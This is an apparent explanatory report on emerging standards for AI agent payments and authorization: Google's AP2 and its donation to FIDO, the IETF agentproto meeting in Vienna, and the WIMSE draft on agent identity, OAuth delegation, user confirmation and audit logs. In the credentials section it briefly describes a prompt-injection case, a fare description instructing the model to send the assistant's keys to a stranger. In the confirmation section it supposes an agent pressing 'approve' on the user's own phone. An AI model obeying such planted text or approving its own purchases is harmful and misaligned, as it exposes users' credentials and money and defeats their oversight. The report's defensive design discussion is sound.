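AP2 similarly handles payment authorisation within the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers a purchase from the shop's catalogue to checkout. Merchants who sell through Google's AI Mode and Gemini use UCP, and the documentation advises them to add AP2 if they plan to let agents buy in the user's absence. When the customer approves a purchase on the spot, according to the documentation, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose. This is reasonable as long as the customer deals directly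 with the merchant's own checkout, with no AI model in between.

If a merchant doesn't support mandates, it can return an error, and the assistant may then fall back on a checkout without agents. The traveller would have to finish the booking herself, which is safe but of little use while she is on a flight.

### From Google to the FIDO Alliance

Google no longer governs the specification alone. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 to the alliance's standards work. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes this as a transfer of ownership that will keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google to record what a user has authorised and to work alongside AP2.

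FIDO's Payments Technical Working Group is to review both contributions and develop them into specifications. Its chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. A second group, on how users delegate actions to agents, began with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the donation also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field. Google's two posts in the second group support that view.

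The card networks' leading role could matter more to the traveller than Google's, because Mastercard and Visa set terms for the banks and merchants that use their cards. If they required a mandate for every purchase by an agent, airlines that accept those cards would have to comply, whatever A2A required. The networks also have an interest in who bears the loss from a bad purchase, and consumers may not like the result. FIDO's work was still under way in September 2026. Even a finished FIDO standard would not change A2A, because only A2A's steering committee can make consent to a purchase mandatory there.

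## The IETF's attempt to form a working group on agent communication

The IETF could influence A2A and MCP by standardising a layer that both would run on. In 2026 a group of engineers asked it to form a working group, called agentproto, to do this. At a meeting in Vienna on 23 July, participants favoured forming the group by 154 to 51, but judged its proposed scope to be wrong by 124 to 38. Neither count was binding. Under the draft charter, the group would have standardised a way for an agent to ask for confirmation before it acts, but would not have addressed how agents behave.

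### From one draft to a meeting in Vienna

The effort goes back to an Internet-Draft of May 2025, *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025). The draft described agents as applications that use language models to perform tasks for people or other agents. Jonathan Rosenberg worked at Five9 at the time, which sells call-centre software, and Cullen Jennings at Cisco, which sells equipment for voice and video calls. Their backgrounds may explain why live voice and video became so prominent in the later proposal.

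Telecom companies were also interested. Two months later, *AI Agent protocols for 6G systems* (Stephan, Schott and colleagues, 2025) set out possible requirements for agents on the next generation of mobile networks. Its five authors worked for Orange, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, China Mobile and Huawei. Like any Internet-Draft, it would expire after six months unless updated.

Rosenberg and the person who wrote the IETF blog post then held a side meeting at IETF 124 in Montreal. By January 2026 there was a "strawman" charter, a rough version meant to attract criticism. That month, Raggett described a plan for three documents on a W3C mailing list: an informational framework, a session protocol, and a protocol for agents to work together on tasks and pass on a user's messages. The last would have come close to what A2A already does, and by July it was no longer in the plan.

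The IETF's first official session on agent communication was the CATALIST BoF ("birds of a feather") on 18 March 2026. IETF participants use BoFs to explore a topic and often to test support for a new working group. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, the organisers wanted to survey the work under way at the W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP (which writes mobile network standards), and to identify what the IETF could usefully take on. They did not intend the meeting to form a working group.

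The agentproto birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session was meant to form a working group on agent communication. Krishnan (2026) requested the session in *Agent Communication Protocols* on behalf of nine proponents, including employees of Cisco, Alibaba, Nokia, Huawei and China Mobile. The IETF received the request on 17 May and approved it on 11 June. Krishnan expected 200 people to attend, and the IETF's attendance list has 368 names.

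### Cancelling the hotel and keeping the flight

The proponents' main example was a business trip. A traveller's assistant has engaged other agents to book her flight and her hotel when she tells it to cancel the hotel and keep the flight. For this to work, roughly the following has to happen:

1. The assistant identifies which of the running jobs concerns the hotel.
2. The cancellation reaches the hotel's agent, even if a travel company's agent sits in between.
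3. It arrives ahead of less urgent data, such as a large file that the hotel's agent is still sending.
4. The hotel's agent stops, along with any agents to which it has passed work. The flight booking continues undisturbed.

The meeting slides, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), include a harder version, in which a traveller who asked for a trip to three cities now wants only two. The downstream agents have to work out which flights and hotels they have already booked, whether anybody has paid and whether refunds are due.

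The proponents argued that existing web protocols handle this badly. HTTP treats each request separately and has no session that begins and ends. WebSocket keeps a connection open but cannot close one part of a conversation and leave the rest running. They thought Media over QUIC, an IETF protocol for live audio and video, was more promising, although it has no features for agents.

They therefore proposed a session protocol between the application (A2A or MCP) and the transport that moves the data. It would set up a session, track its context, recover after a network or server failure, and end the session when the work was done. A single session could include several agents and carry voice, chat and tool call results. The slides also mention a "hierarchical session tree". In the example, the hotel and the flight would presumably be separate branches, so the assistant could close one without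 affecting the other.

Several participants doubted that this needed a new protocol. George Fletcher said it did not seem specific to AI. Mark Nottingham asked why building context management into the protocol was better than leaving it to the programs at each end. Richard Barnes thought it looked like a problem for applications, and asked for an example of such a session layer in a less dynamic setting. The business trip example partly answers Nottingham's question. The assistant can manage its own records, but it can't make four companies' agents interpret "cancel the hotel" the same way unless they share a format for it. That format could still be part of A2A, though, and wouldn't necessarily need a separate layer beneath it.

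The second main document would be a framework describing how the session protocol fits with transport, identity, authorization and discovery. Work on these documents had begun before the meeting. By early July the IETF listed twelve related drafts, including one on use cases and one on running MCP over Media over QUIC. *AIPF* (2026), a framework draft from June, expires on 25 December unless somebody renews it.

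### What the draft charter covered and excluded

The draft charter touched on all six kinds of safety requirement, but a charter does not set mandatory rules for software. Any such rules would come later, in the working group's documents.

| Safety matter | What the draft charter provided for | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | An identity for the agent that is separate from its user's | WIMSE, an IETF group on the identity of running software, for any new mechanism |
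| Authorization and delegation | Access tokens limited to specific operations, and authority that passes along chains of agents | The IETF's OAuth group, for any extension to OAuth |
| User approval | "a way of requesting confirmation" before an agent acts | agentproto, in the framework |
| Revocation | Withdrawing an agent's access independently of its user's | Nobody in particular, as the charter gives this only as a benefit of separate identities |
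| Audit | Telling an agent's actions from its user's, and "evidence requirements" for what agents do | agentproto, in the framework |
| Agent behaviour | Out of scope | Nobody |

The exclusion of behaviour covers standardising "agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics". It also covers "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating, but "mitigating the impact of hallucinations via protocol-level user confirmation" remains in scope.

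Suppose the assistant misreads a fare and concludes that the $900 seat is within the traveller's $200 limit. The group would not have tried to prevent this mistake, but it could have standardised the message that asks her to confirm the purchase. Developers would have designed the screen that shows her the message. The charter called only for a way to request confirmation. A working group could have added a rule that agents MUST request it, or copied A2A, whose approval procedure binds only agents that decide to ask.

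The charter also excluded how an agent reasons, but the framework was to cover permissions with "dynamic behavioral boundaries", which vary with the circumstances. For example, an airline might let an assistant change a seat at any time but require a new confirmation before it buys a ticket. This exclusion is sensible because the airline can check the assistant's permissions but not its reasoning.

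### Objections about safety

The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe the debate. They are a draft that Orie Steele, one of the chairs, compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' minutes, the chat and the slides, so the attributions to speakers are provisional.

Altanai Bisht objected to excluding behavioural security altogether. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect fake calls and synthetic media, without expecting it to solve deepfakes. The exclusion is slightly narrower than Bisht suggested, since user confirmation stays in scope, but that exception does not cover audit signals. The charter treated auditing as a way to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, which would not reveal that a voice on a call was synthetic. One more sentence in the charter could have allowed for such signals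 without making the IETF responsible for what AI models do.

Naveed Ihsanullah raised the question of who answers for an agent after its work is finished. If the traveller disputes the $900 charge a month later, the session will have ended and the assistant's credentials will have expired. Ihsanullah argued that an audit trail is worth building only if it identifies who was responsible, and that the credentials WIMSE and OAuth deal with serve running software and don't establish a lasting owner. He asked whether the group would include durable ownership in its gap analysis or assume that someone else was covering it. Thomas Hardjono similarly asked whether the framework would provide for agent ownership so that legal liability could be assigned, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. The minutes contain no direct reply to either.

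This seems to be a gap. A protocol could require an agent to name a person or company that remains answerable for it, though it can't decide whether the traveller, the assistant's developer or the airline should pay. The main drawback would be the loss of privacy, because a permanent identifier for the traveller would let every company she dealt with track her. Nicholas Jones suggested that one organisation might pass trust in a request to another without passing on the requester's identity. Naming the company behind the assistant instead of the traveller would achieve much of this.

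Pamela Dingle said that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. The hotel's agent might already have passed work to a third company and gone offline by the time the traveller changes her mind. A session protocol could help stop work in progress, but ending a session, like cancelling an A2A task, would not necessarily withdraw the assistant's authority.

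Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 framework, described a related idea from a newer proposal called AAuth, the "mission", which gives context to many interactions toward one goal. Ted Hardie replied that the token showing that a message belongs to a mission should be separate from the token that authorizes an action. His advice is sound, because otherwise anyone who learned the mission's identifier might use it to buy a ticket. But with separate tokens, the protocol needs an explicit rule that ending a mission also cancels the authority granted for it. Dingle wanted the charter to discuss revocation.

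Stephen Farrell raised a more basic concern, that nobody had produced a proof of concept for safely handling authorization information, which he assumed would accumulate at every step along a chain of agents. He suggested that it might be best to drop the framework and wait for others to build a proof of concept before deciding which gaps to fill. Kathleen Moriarty added that people had found OAuth a poor fit and had already proposed alternatives. Jennings, one of the proponents, conceded that some uses may not be possible with reasonable security today, but saw this as a reason to do the work at the IETF, given its rigour about security and privacy.

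Suresh Krishnan answered that the OAuth group should handle what an agent is, what it may do and how others learn the policy that governs it. Justin Richer described the framework as a set of slots for the identity and authorization groups to fill. This division lets specialists design the tokens and reduces the risk that two IETF standards will contradict each other. It doesn't remove Farrell's concern, though, because somebody still has to show that the pieces are safe in combination. If agentproto found that OAuth lacked a safeguard, it could only raise the matter with the OAuth group, which would decide what to do. Durable ownership could easily end up with no group responsible for it.

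### Discovery and collaboration as separate efforts

Two other BoFs in Vienna covered related problems. DAWN deals with how an agent finds another agent that has the abilities it needs. According to the news site Forkast, its charter relied on DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses, and excluded complex communication between agents after they had found each other. Hayes's *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (2026) reported that the meeting reviewed a charter without adopting it, which would be normal, since only the IETF's steering group can approve a charter. The other BoF, DMSC (dynamic multi-agent secured collaboration), was not meant to form a working group. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* describes its subject as an agent gateway that would help agents work together using mechanisms defined by other groups. For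 the traveller, DAWN would help the assistant find the airline's agent, agentproto would maintain their conversation, and a gateway might stand between the two companies' systems.

### Why A2A and MCP would adopt an IETF layer

Santosh Pallagatti asked why the A2A and MCP communities, which already manage sessions and context at scale, would rebuild on something new from the IETF. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has IDs for tasks and artifacts, and a context ID that agents working towards the same objective can share. MCP was moving in the opposite direction from the proposal, and its maintainers removed sessions from the protocol in the revision dated five days after the meeting.

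Rosenberg, a proponent, replied that a protocol can offer sessions and still let an operator spread the load over many machines, and that MCP's difficulty in doing so showed the need for a new protocol. Another proponent, Suhas Nandakumar, spoke as an implementer. He described dozens of agent frameworks that each have their own transport, so that developers have to write custom code for every pairing, and complained of security gaps and of real-time features added as an afterthought. The draft charter presented the session protocol as something A2A and MCP could use, not as a replacement for either.

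These arguments are most convincing for voice and video. An assistant that talks to the traveller while other agents send it fares and documents has to stop speaking the moment she interrupts, which is awkward to arrange with separate HTTP requests. The benefit is much smaller for a text-only rebooking, and A2A's existing messages may well be good enough for that.

Brian Trammell suggested a more modest contribution. The working group would precisely define what a context ID means, and the definition could fit into A2A and other protocols. This would require much less of A2A's maintainers than a new layer would. It could also help with audits, because investigators could match records across companies that treated the ID the same way. Trammell noted that operators already attach trace IDs to requests inside closed systems, but that the method doesn't carry over to open ones.

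Even so, A2A's steering committee would have to agree, and of the proponents' companies named above, only Cisco has a seat on it. None of them is a Platinum member of the AAIF, so none has a vote on its technical committee. The proponents do have some contacts in the projects. When requesting the meeting, Krishnan promised coordination through people who take part in both the IETF and the open-source work, and Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that somebody from MCP had proposed a change to the charter. This shows some willingness to cooperate, but it is far from a commitment to use the result.

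### The show of hands and what followed

At the end of the session the chairs asked eight questions.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
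| Should a working group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People could support forming a group while rejecting its proposed scope, because the question about forming one referred to a charter "based on" the draft, which left room for revision. At least 73 of the 124 people who thought the scope was incorrect did not vote against a working group.

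They disliked the scope for different reasons. Arnaud Taddei opposed the framework and wanted to concentrate on combining voice, video and text. Hardie wanted to write the framework first and to present the session protocol as a way of passing context between organisations. Trammell wanted the smallest set of features that would work, while Bisht and Dingle wanted the charter to address more. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, warned afterwards against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete". The 124 votes are therefore weak evidence of whether participants wanted more or less work on safety.

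The answers on implementation are the most discouraging for the proponents, because the IETF prizes running code. Fewer than a third as many people offered to build the protocols as offered to write or review drafts. However, the chairs added this question during the session, and some engineers may have been reluctant to commit their employers without asking. Without a settled design, they also could not easily tell what they would be agreeing to build.

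Hayes wrote afterwards that participants had "voted 154-51 to charter" the group, but the show of hands only gave the chairs a sense of the room. The chairs still had to confirm consensus on a mailing list, and the steering group would then have to approve a charter. The IETF had listed agentproto as "Not chartered yet" before the meeting, and it remained unchartered after the vote.

The chairs planned to reopen discussion of the charter and its scope, and Krishnan asked them to set a deadline for comments to keep the effort from losing momentum. Charles Eckel, the IETF area director responsible for the proposal, confirmed that there would be a new mailing list and welcomed changes to the text. Agentproto's status since July is unclear, including whether the steering group has approved a revised charter and whether IETF 127, scheduled for the week of 16 November 2026 in San Francisco, settled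 the matter.

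## The IETF draft on authenticating and authorizing agents

The engineers behind agentproto planned to leave agents' identities to the IETF's WIMSE working group and access tokens to its OAuth group. Since the Vienna meeting, WIMSE has adopted a document that covers both, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It describes how an agent can prove its identity, obtain a user's authority and leave a record of what it did, mostly using existing standards. Its rules on user approval and audit are stricter than those in A2A or MCP, but the document is Informational, so its MUSTs bind only people who choose to follow it.

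### From four authors to a working group

Kasselman and three co-authors submitted the first version of the draft on 2 March 2026, under their own names. The four worked for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Nick Steele of OpenAI joined them later that month, and Aaron Parecki of Okta, which sells login services, had joined by 1 June. Over the same period, the abstract changed from proposing "a model" to proposing "best practices".

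No IETF group was clearly responsible for the subject. The IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a set of slides for the March meeting in Shenzhen, lists three options for the draft: sponsorship by an area director, an existing group (OAuth or WIMSE), or a new group. WIMSE, which Justin Richer and Kasselman chair according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, discussed the draft at an online meeting on 3 June and again in Vienna on 20 July. Richer then promised a call for adoption because there seemed to be enough support.

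The WIMSE working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the draft's status page, last updated on 9 September. Adoption gives the group control of the text, and Richer described the draft in June as a starting point, so the group may rewrite any of the rules below. Those rules come from the version of 6 July, the last one the six authors published by themselves.

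### Treating the assistant as a running program

WIMSE stands for Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as "software executing for a specific purpose". A workload may consist of several running copies. An airline's seat-inventory service is a workload, and so is the program that charges a customer's card. Large companies already give such programs their own identities, so that the payment program can distinguish the booking system's requests from an intruder's.

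Kasselman and colleagues describe an agent as a workload that runs in a loop. The agent gives the available information to a language model, calls the tool selected by the model's output, and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the task ends. They conclude that the tools built for other workloads will also work for agents. At the June meeting, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman complained that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols and said that AI is software, so nobody has to start from scratch. Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, recalls that new proposals for agent identity kept starting from first principles even though the identity community had spent most of two decades on standards that companies use "at planet scale".

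Several authors work for companies that sell login or identity products, and those companies have a commercial reason to prefer the standards their products support. But the technical argument doesn't depend on this, because the designers of a new protocol would have to rediscover attacks that OAuth's designers have spent years defending against.

According to the IETF notes of the Vienna session, Pamela Dingle did not accept the premise that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program that has only a client ID and a secret would count as one. Another participant opposed the work at that stage because it conflated definitions.

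Yaron Sheffer, who supported the draft, raised a more practical objection in a detailed review in June. He argued that the workload model suits a company that builds, runs and checks its own software. It suits bought or rented agents much less, because the company deploying them may be unable to inspect them, give them credentials or control how long their identities last. The July version does not address this. The traveller is in an even weaker position than such a company, since she can't inspect her assistant at all and has to rely on its supplier. The rest of the example assumes that the supplier runs the assistant on its own servers and that the app on her phone is only the interface.

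### Identifier, credential and proof of the running software

Kasselman and colleagues arrange the functions an agent needs in a stack, in which each layer relies on the ones below, and call it an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Sheffer pointed out that the text hardly used the term and asked them to use it consistently or drop it. The adopted document's name includes the term.

The identifier is the bottom layer. Every agent MUST have exactly one WIMSE identifier, an address-like string that is unique within a trust domain (the systems that rely on one organisation's identity authority). The identifier may use the format of SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an older set of specifications that many companies already use for workloads. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain and a path, so the assistant's might combine its supplier's name with "travel-assistant".

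Anyone can copy an identifier, so the next layer is a credential that ties the identifier to a public key. The credential can be a certificate or a signed token called a workload identity token. The assistant proves that the credential belongs to it by signing something with the matching private key. Credentials MUST have an expiry time and SHOULD be short-lived.

An API key can't establish an agent's identity because it is a fixed string that works for anyone who has it, and it usually lasts a long time. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity", but only in a note that contains no MUST NOT. The draft does say that agents MUST have credentials cryptographically bound to their identifiers, which indirectly rules out an agent that has only an API key. An agent with a proper credential MAY still exchange it for a secondary one to reach an older system,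 and the draft doesn't clearly forbid that secondary credential from being an API key. A2A accepts API keys without any such reservation.

The third layer supplies credentials while the agent is running. The supplier's identity system collects evidence about the assistant, such as where it is running, whether its software has been altered and what the machine's security hardware reports. If the evidence satisfies the supplier's own policy, the system issues a credential, and it repeats the check at each renewal. The system would therefore refuse to give an altered copy of the assistant a new credential at the next renewal, which might be within an hour.

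The quality of this check depends on the supplier. The draft requires no particular kind of evidence, and a single signal may be enough for low-risk uses. The credential the airline receives MAY include some of this evidence, but it can also include none.

One AI-specific rule at this layer is that the language model MUST NOT have access to the agent's credentials. Sheffer had asked for this rule in June because hidden instructions can cause the model to leak or misuse a key. In reply to his review, Songbo Bu proposed that a separate component hold the keys, receive narrow requests from the model and refuse them where necessary. If a fare description contains an instruction to send the assistant's keys to a stranger, the model has no keys to send. The model can still send the component a request to buy the wrong seat, so much depends on the component's own rules.

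### Proving identity on every request

The assistant and the airline's agent can use mutual TLS, which A2A also supports, to verify each other's identity. This addresses both the traveller's and the airline's concerns about impostors. It fails when an intermediary decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, as the gateways and load balancers in front of large websites do, because the airline's agent is then connected to the gateway rather than to the assistant.

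The draft's other two methods attach the proof to the message. In one, the assistant signs a proof token for each request, containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of its workload identity token. In the other, it signs parts of the HTTP request. Both kinds of proof remain valid when the request passes through a gateway. But somebody could copy a signed message and send it again, so implementations MUST consider this risk. The unique number helps the airline spot a repeat.

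The airline also needs the supplier's public keys before it can check anything. Companies that work together can exchange keys in advance, but an airline can't do that with the supplier of every assistant that might call. WIMSE's architecture left how to find keys out of scope. Arndt Schwenkschuster and Yaroslav Rosomakho proposed in Vienna that each trust domain publish its keys in a file, as OAuth servers already do with their details. Until something like this exists, the method works best between companies that already know each other.

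Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on how automated visitors identify themselves to websites. Sheffer said in Vienna, in response to a question, that WIMSE's signatures for HTTP requests were not aligned with that work. An assistant that both calls the airline's agent and reads the airline's web pages might therefore need two ways to sign its requests.

### The traveller's authority, hop by hop

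For authorization, Kasselman and colleagues rely on OAuth. The traveller asks to be home by Friday night for at most $200 extra, and suppose that the new flight also requires a night in a hotel, which the airline's agent books. Under the draft it would go roughly like this:

1. The supplier's identity system checks the assistant and gives it a short-lived credential.
2. The assistant sends the traveller to the airline's login server. She logs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves a change to her booking.
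3. The assistant exchanges the resulting code for an access token. It proves its identity with the credential from step 1, where an older OAuth client would have used a fixed secret.
4. It sends the access token to the airline's agent. The token identifies both the assistant (as the client) and the traveller (as the subject).
5. The airline's agent exchanges the access token for a transaction token before it calls the airline's own seat and payment systems. The transaction token works only inside the airline and only for this purchase. If somebody finds it in a log and changes the price from $150 to $900, it is useless.
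6. The hotel has its own login server. The airline's agent obtains a grant addressed to that server and exchanges it there for a new access token, which it presents to the hotel.

Step 4 adds the user's identity, which A2A messages don't include. The airline's systems MUST consider both identities, the traveller's and her assistant's, when they decide what to allow. For example, they could let the traveller change any seat herself but let her assistant change only Friday's.

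The airline's agent can therefore verify that the assistant holds the key for its identifier, that the traveller logged in and approved some access, and that the token has not expired. Whether she approved a particular fare depends on what the login server showed her.

The hotel knows less, since its token should name the traveller but the draft doesn't specify how to list the agents that handled the request before it arrived. In a chat log from the June meeting, published by the IETF (2026), Kasselman suggested that an existing OAuth field for the party acting on a user's behalf might help. A full list would reduce privacy, though. Exchanges between organisations MUST disclose only what the recipient needs for its decision, and a hotel has no obvious need to know which company supplied the traveller's assistant.

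Under the draft, agents SHOULD request the minimum access, and narrower tokens SHOULD replace broad ones as a request passes between services, but no general rule requires each new token to be narrower than the last. Sheffer found a specific weakness when an agent exchanges an access token for a transaction token, and then exchanges that for another access token. Transaction tokens have no standard field for scope, so it isn't clear how the last token inherits the limits of the first. He asked for the problem to be solved or at least marked as open, and the July version does neither.

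### From a mission to a list of permissions

Kasselman and colleagues call "Home by Friday night for at most $200" a mission, the objective an agent receives, usually in ordinary language. Before step 2, someone or something has to turn the mission into permissions the airline recognizes. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step, but say the method is outside the draft's scope.

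Planning which permissions to request is probably the hardest part. If a language model does it, the model may request "manage bookings" when the narrower "change Friday's flight" was available, and the traveller sees only the result on the airline's consent page. The $200 limit may be lost, because many login servers have no permission that includes a price. It is still reasonable for the draft to leave the method open, because it covers existing standards and none of them translates a sentence into OAuth scopes.

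AAuth, the newer proposal that Dick Hardt described at the agentproto meeting, keeps the mission attached to later interactions, so the airline and the hotel could both see that they were working on the same trip. In the WIMSE draft, the agent uses the mission only to determine which permissions to request. AAuth's approach looks better for a trip with several bookings, if it keeps the mission separate from the authority to buy, as Ted Hardie advised.

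### Asking the traveller on her own phone

A2A lets the assistant answer a request for approval in any way, and MCP leaves the approval button to the application. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires more than either protocol. An agent MUST NOT treat a click in its own interface as sufficient authorization. The confirmation has to lead to a grant from the authorization server, which makes the final decision.

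Suppose the only seat left costs $900. The assistant asks the airline's login server for permission to buy it, and the server sends a notification to an authenticator app on the traveller's phone, where she approves or refuses. The assistant never handles her credentials, and the airline has its own evidence of her answer, so it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's assurance. The protocol for this is called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA).

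One difficulty with CIBA is that the client has to start the process. If the airline's agent finds halfway through the job that it needs a confirmation, CIBA doesn't fit well, according to a note in the draft. The June minutes record some debate over whether such late approvals belong in the application instead.

Sheffer raised the other issue, which is that CIBA assumes a separate device, but the traveller may be using the assistant on the same phone that receives the notification. Ordinary two-step login protects her from an outside attacker, but the main concern here is an agent that exceeds its authority. An assistant that controls her screen might be able to press "approve" itself.

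The draft also does not say when to ask for confirmation. The authorization server MAY conclude that a request needs explicit confirmation, and SHOULD then either refuse the request or obtain the confirmation. An airline that never reaches this conclusion can sell the $900 seat based on the approval in step 2. A talk on human authorization as evidence for whoever checks a request was also scheduled for the session in Vienna, but the speaker did not appear.

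### Withdrawing access and keeping the evidence

The draft's first method for revoking access is to let credentials expire quickly. If the assistant's access token lasts ten minutes, the traveller's risk is limited to those ten minutes, as long as the login server refuses to issue another token.

Companies can respond faster by using the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets one system notify others of a security event. If she withdraws her permission at the airline, the airline's login server sends a notice that the session has ended. Every recipient MUST enforce the notice "without undue delay" and stop using tokens it has stored. But subscribing is optional (MAY), so a hotel that hasn't subscribed could keep accepting its token until the token expires. Withdrawing permission also doesn't cancel a ticket that the airline has already issued.

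The rules on records are the strongest in the document. Companies MUST keep durable audit logs that reveal tampering. Each entry MUST record:

- the agent's identifier, and the user or system it acted for
- the resource, the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier that links related requests
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

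If the traveller disputes the $900 charge a month later, the airline's log should show which assistant asked for the seat, that it was acting for her, and why the airline allowed the request, but A2A only recommends an audit trail.

However, investigators might not be able to trace the log to anyone. Sheffer pointed out that the draft covers issuing and renewing credentials but not retiring an agent, and that investigators need to be able to look up an identifier after the agent has gone. The July version still covers only issuing and renewal. It also sets no minimum period for keeping logs, leaving that to each company's security policy. The draft therefore doesn't answer Naveed Ihsanullah's question at the agentproto meeting either, about who is responsible for an agent once its work is over.

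Policy, the settings that govern the whole system, and compliance, which means checking what happened against that policy, apply to every layer. The draft leaves both out of scope because they depend on the business and local law. Sheffer doubted this was a good enough reason. Companies may have quite different policies and still need a common format for exchanging them, especially when a request passes from an airline to a hotel.

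### What MUST means in an Informational document

In the table, each step applies to a company that has decided to follow the draft.

| Rule | Operative words | Step within the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent one identifier | "MUST be assigned exactly one WIMSE identifier" | Mandatory |
| Tie credentials to the identifier | "MUST possess credentials that provide a cryptographic binding" | Mandatory |
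| Avoid static API keys | "an antipattern for agent identity" | Advice in a note, with no key word |
| Keep credentials from the language model | "MUST NOT have access to an agent's credentials" | Mandatory |
| Use a given method to check the software | "does not require any particular posture assessment mechanism" | Optional |
| Ask for as little access as possible | "SHOULD request only the minimum scopes" | Recommended |
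| Decide that the user must confirm | "MAY conclude" | Optional |
| Reject approval given only in the agent's interface | "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization" | Mandatory |
| Subscribe to notices of revocation | "MAY subscribe to change notifications" | Optional |
| Stop using tokens after such a notice | "MUST NOT continue to be used" | Conditional |
| Keep audit logs | "MUST produce durable audit logs" | Mandatory |
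| Turn a mission into permissions | "out of scope of this specification" | Out of scope |
| Set a common policy | "out of scope for this framework" | Out of scope |

An Informational RFC does not set a standard, so its MUSTs only describe what someone has to do to follow it. An airline could ignore every row of the table and still conform to A2A and MCP, because neither protocol requires companies to follow the draft.

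Sheffer found the capitalised words unusual for this kind of document and potentially confusing. Many of the requirements they mark repeat rules from the standards that the draft combines. A company that uses one of those standards already has to follow its rules, whatever happens to the WIMSE document. The new rules, such as the one that keeps credentials from the model, are not in any of those standards.

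He suggested a different status. A best current practice would have the same standing as the IETF's security advice for OAuth, while a standards-track document could specify exactly how the pieces fit together. Kasselman said in June that the group's charter allows for best-practice documents. The July version describes its contents as "best current practices" but is still labeled Informational, and the intended status is blank on the draft's status page. Best current practice seems the better fit, since the draft is mostly advice on using other standards well.

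Some of those other standards aren't finished yet. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, 2026), which defines the format of the assistant's basic credential, was still a draft in October. In Vienna, Charles Eckel, the responsible area director, urged the group to finish its existing documents first, because agentproto is supposed to reuse much of that work.

### Whether OAuth fits agents

Kathleen Moriarty had told the agentproto meeting that people found OAuth a poor fit for agents. Sheffer made a more specific complaint in the WIMSE discussions in June, calling the draft a "shopping list of standards". He thought an airline's programmers could read all of it without learning when they need OAuth and when a WIMSE credential is enough. If the airline's booking agent calls the airline's own seat system, the seat system can check the caller's identity and immediately allow or refuse the request,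 whereas OAuth adds a round trip to another server. Sheffer proposed using WIMSE alone inside one organisation and adding OAuth only where an agent has to show that it acts for somebody else. Campbell made a similar distinction in Vienna, with OAuth used outside a trust domain and WIMSE inside it.

Long chains of delegation across organizations are another problem. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that the existing mechanisms were designed for a single trust domain and a small number of hops. When one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third at another company, the tokens don't adequately express, limit or verify the third agent's authority. The hotel in step 6 is a mild case, with only two hops. A better test would be a hotel that passes the job to a booking platform, which passes it to a cleaning contractor's agent.

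Karthik Rampalli described a related weakness in Vienna. An agent that coordinates a job often starts helper agents and lets them use its credentials. The airline then can't tell which agent made a request, and a break-in at the coordinator affects the whole chain. His draft would record each hop separately. Lombardo asked how helpers could share a credential if using it requires a private key, and Parecki answered that OAuth already has features that could prevent the sharing.

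That exchange is typical of the reply to the critics. The authors don't claim that the existing standards are complete. They want to fix the gaps "surgically", in whichever group owns the standard concerned. This is convincing for the ordinary case, where the traveller logs in at one airline and approves a change, because OAuth has handled such cases for years. It is less convincing for long chains and for approvals in the middle of a task. Nobody at either meeting pointed to a working example of a long chain, and according to the draft's own notes, mid-task approvals need more design work. In June, Paul Carleton asked for specific deployments that show delegation at work, which would do more to settle the dispute than more drafts.

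### Other drafts on the same ground

*Further considerations on AI Agent Authentication and Authorization Based on OAuth Extension* (Yao, 2025), a China Mobile draft, extends OAuth itself and proposes new workflows for agents. If OAuth's normal sequence doesn't suit agents, changing it is the direct solution. But every login server would have to support the new version before an assistant could rely on it, whereas the WIMSE draft can start from what servers do now.

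*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, by Ni and Liu of Huawei (2026), also builds on WIMSE and aims to give agents their own identities and a way to manage their credentials. That version is dated 28 February, two days before Kasselman and colleagues submitted their draft, so Kasselman and colleagues were not alone in treating agents as workloads.

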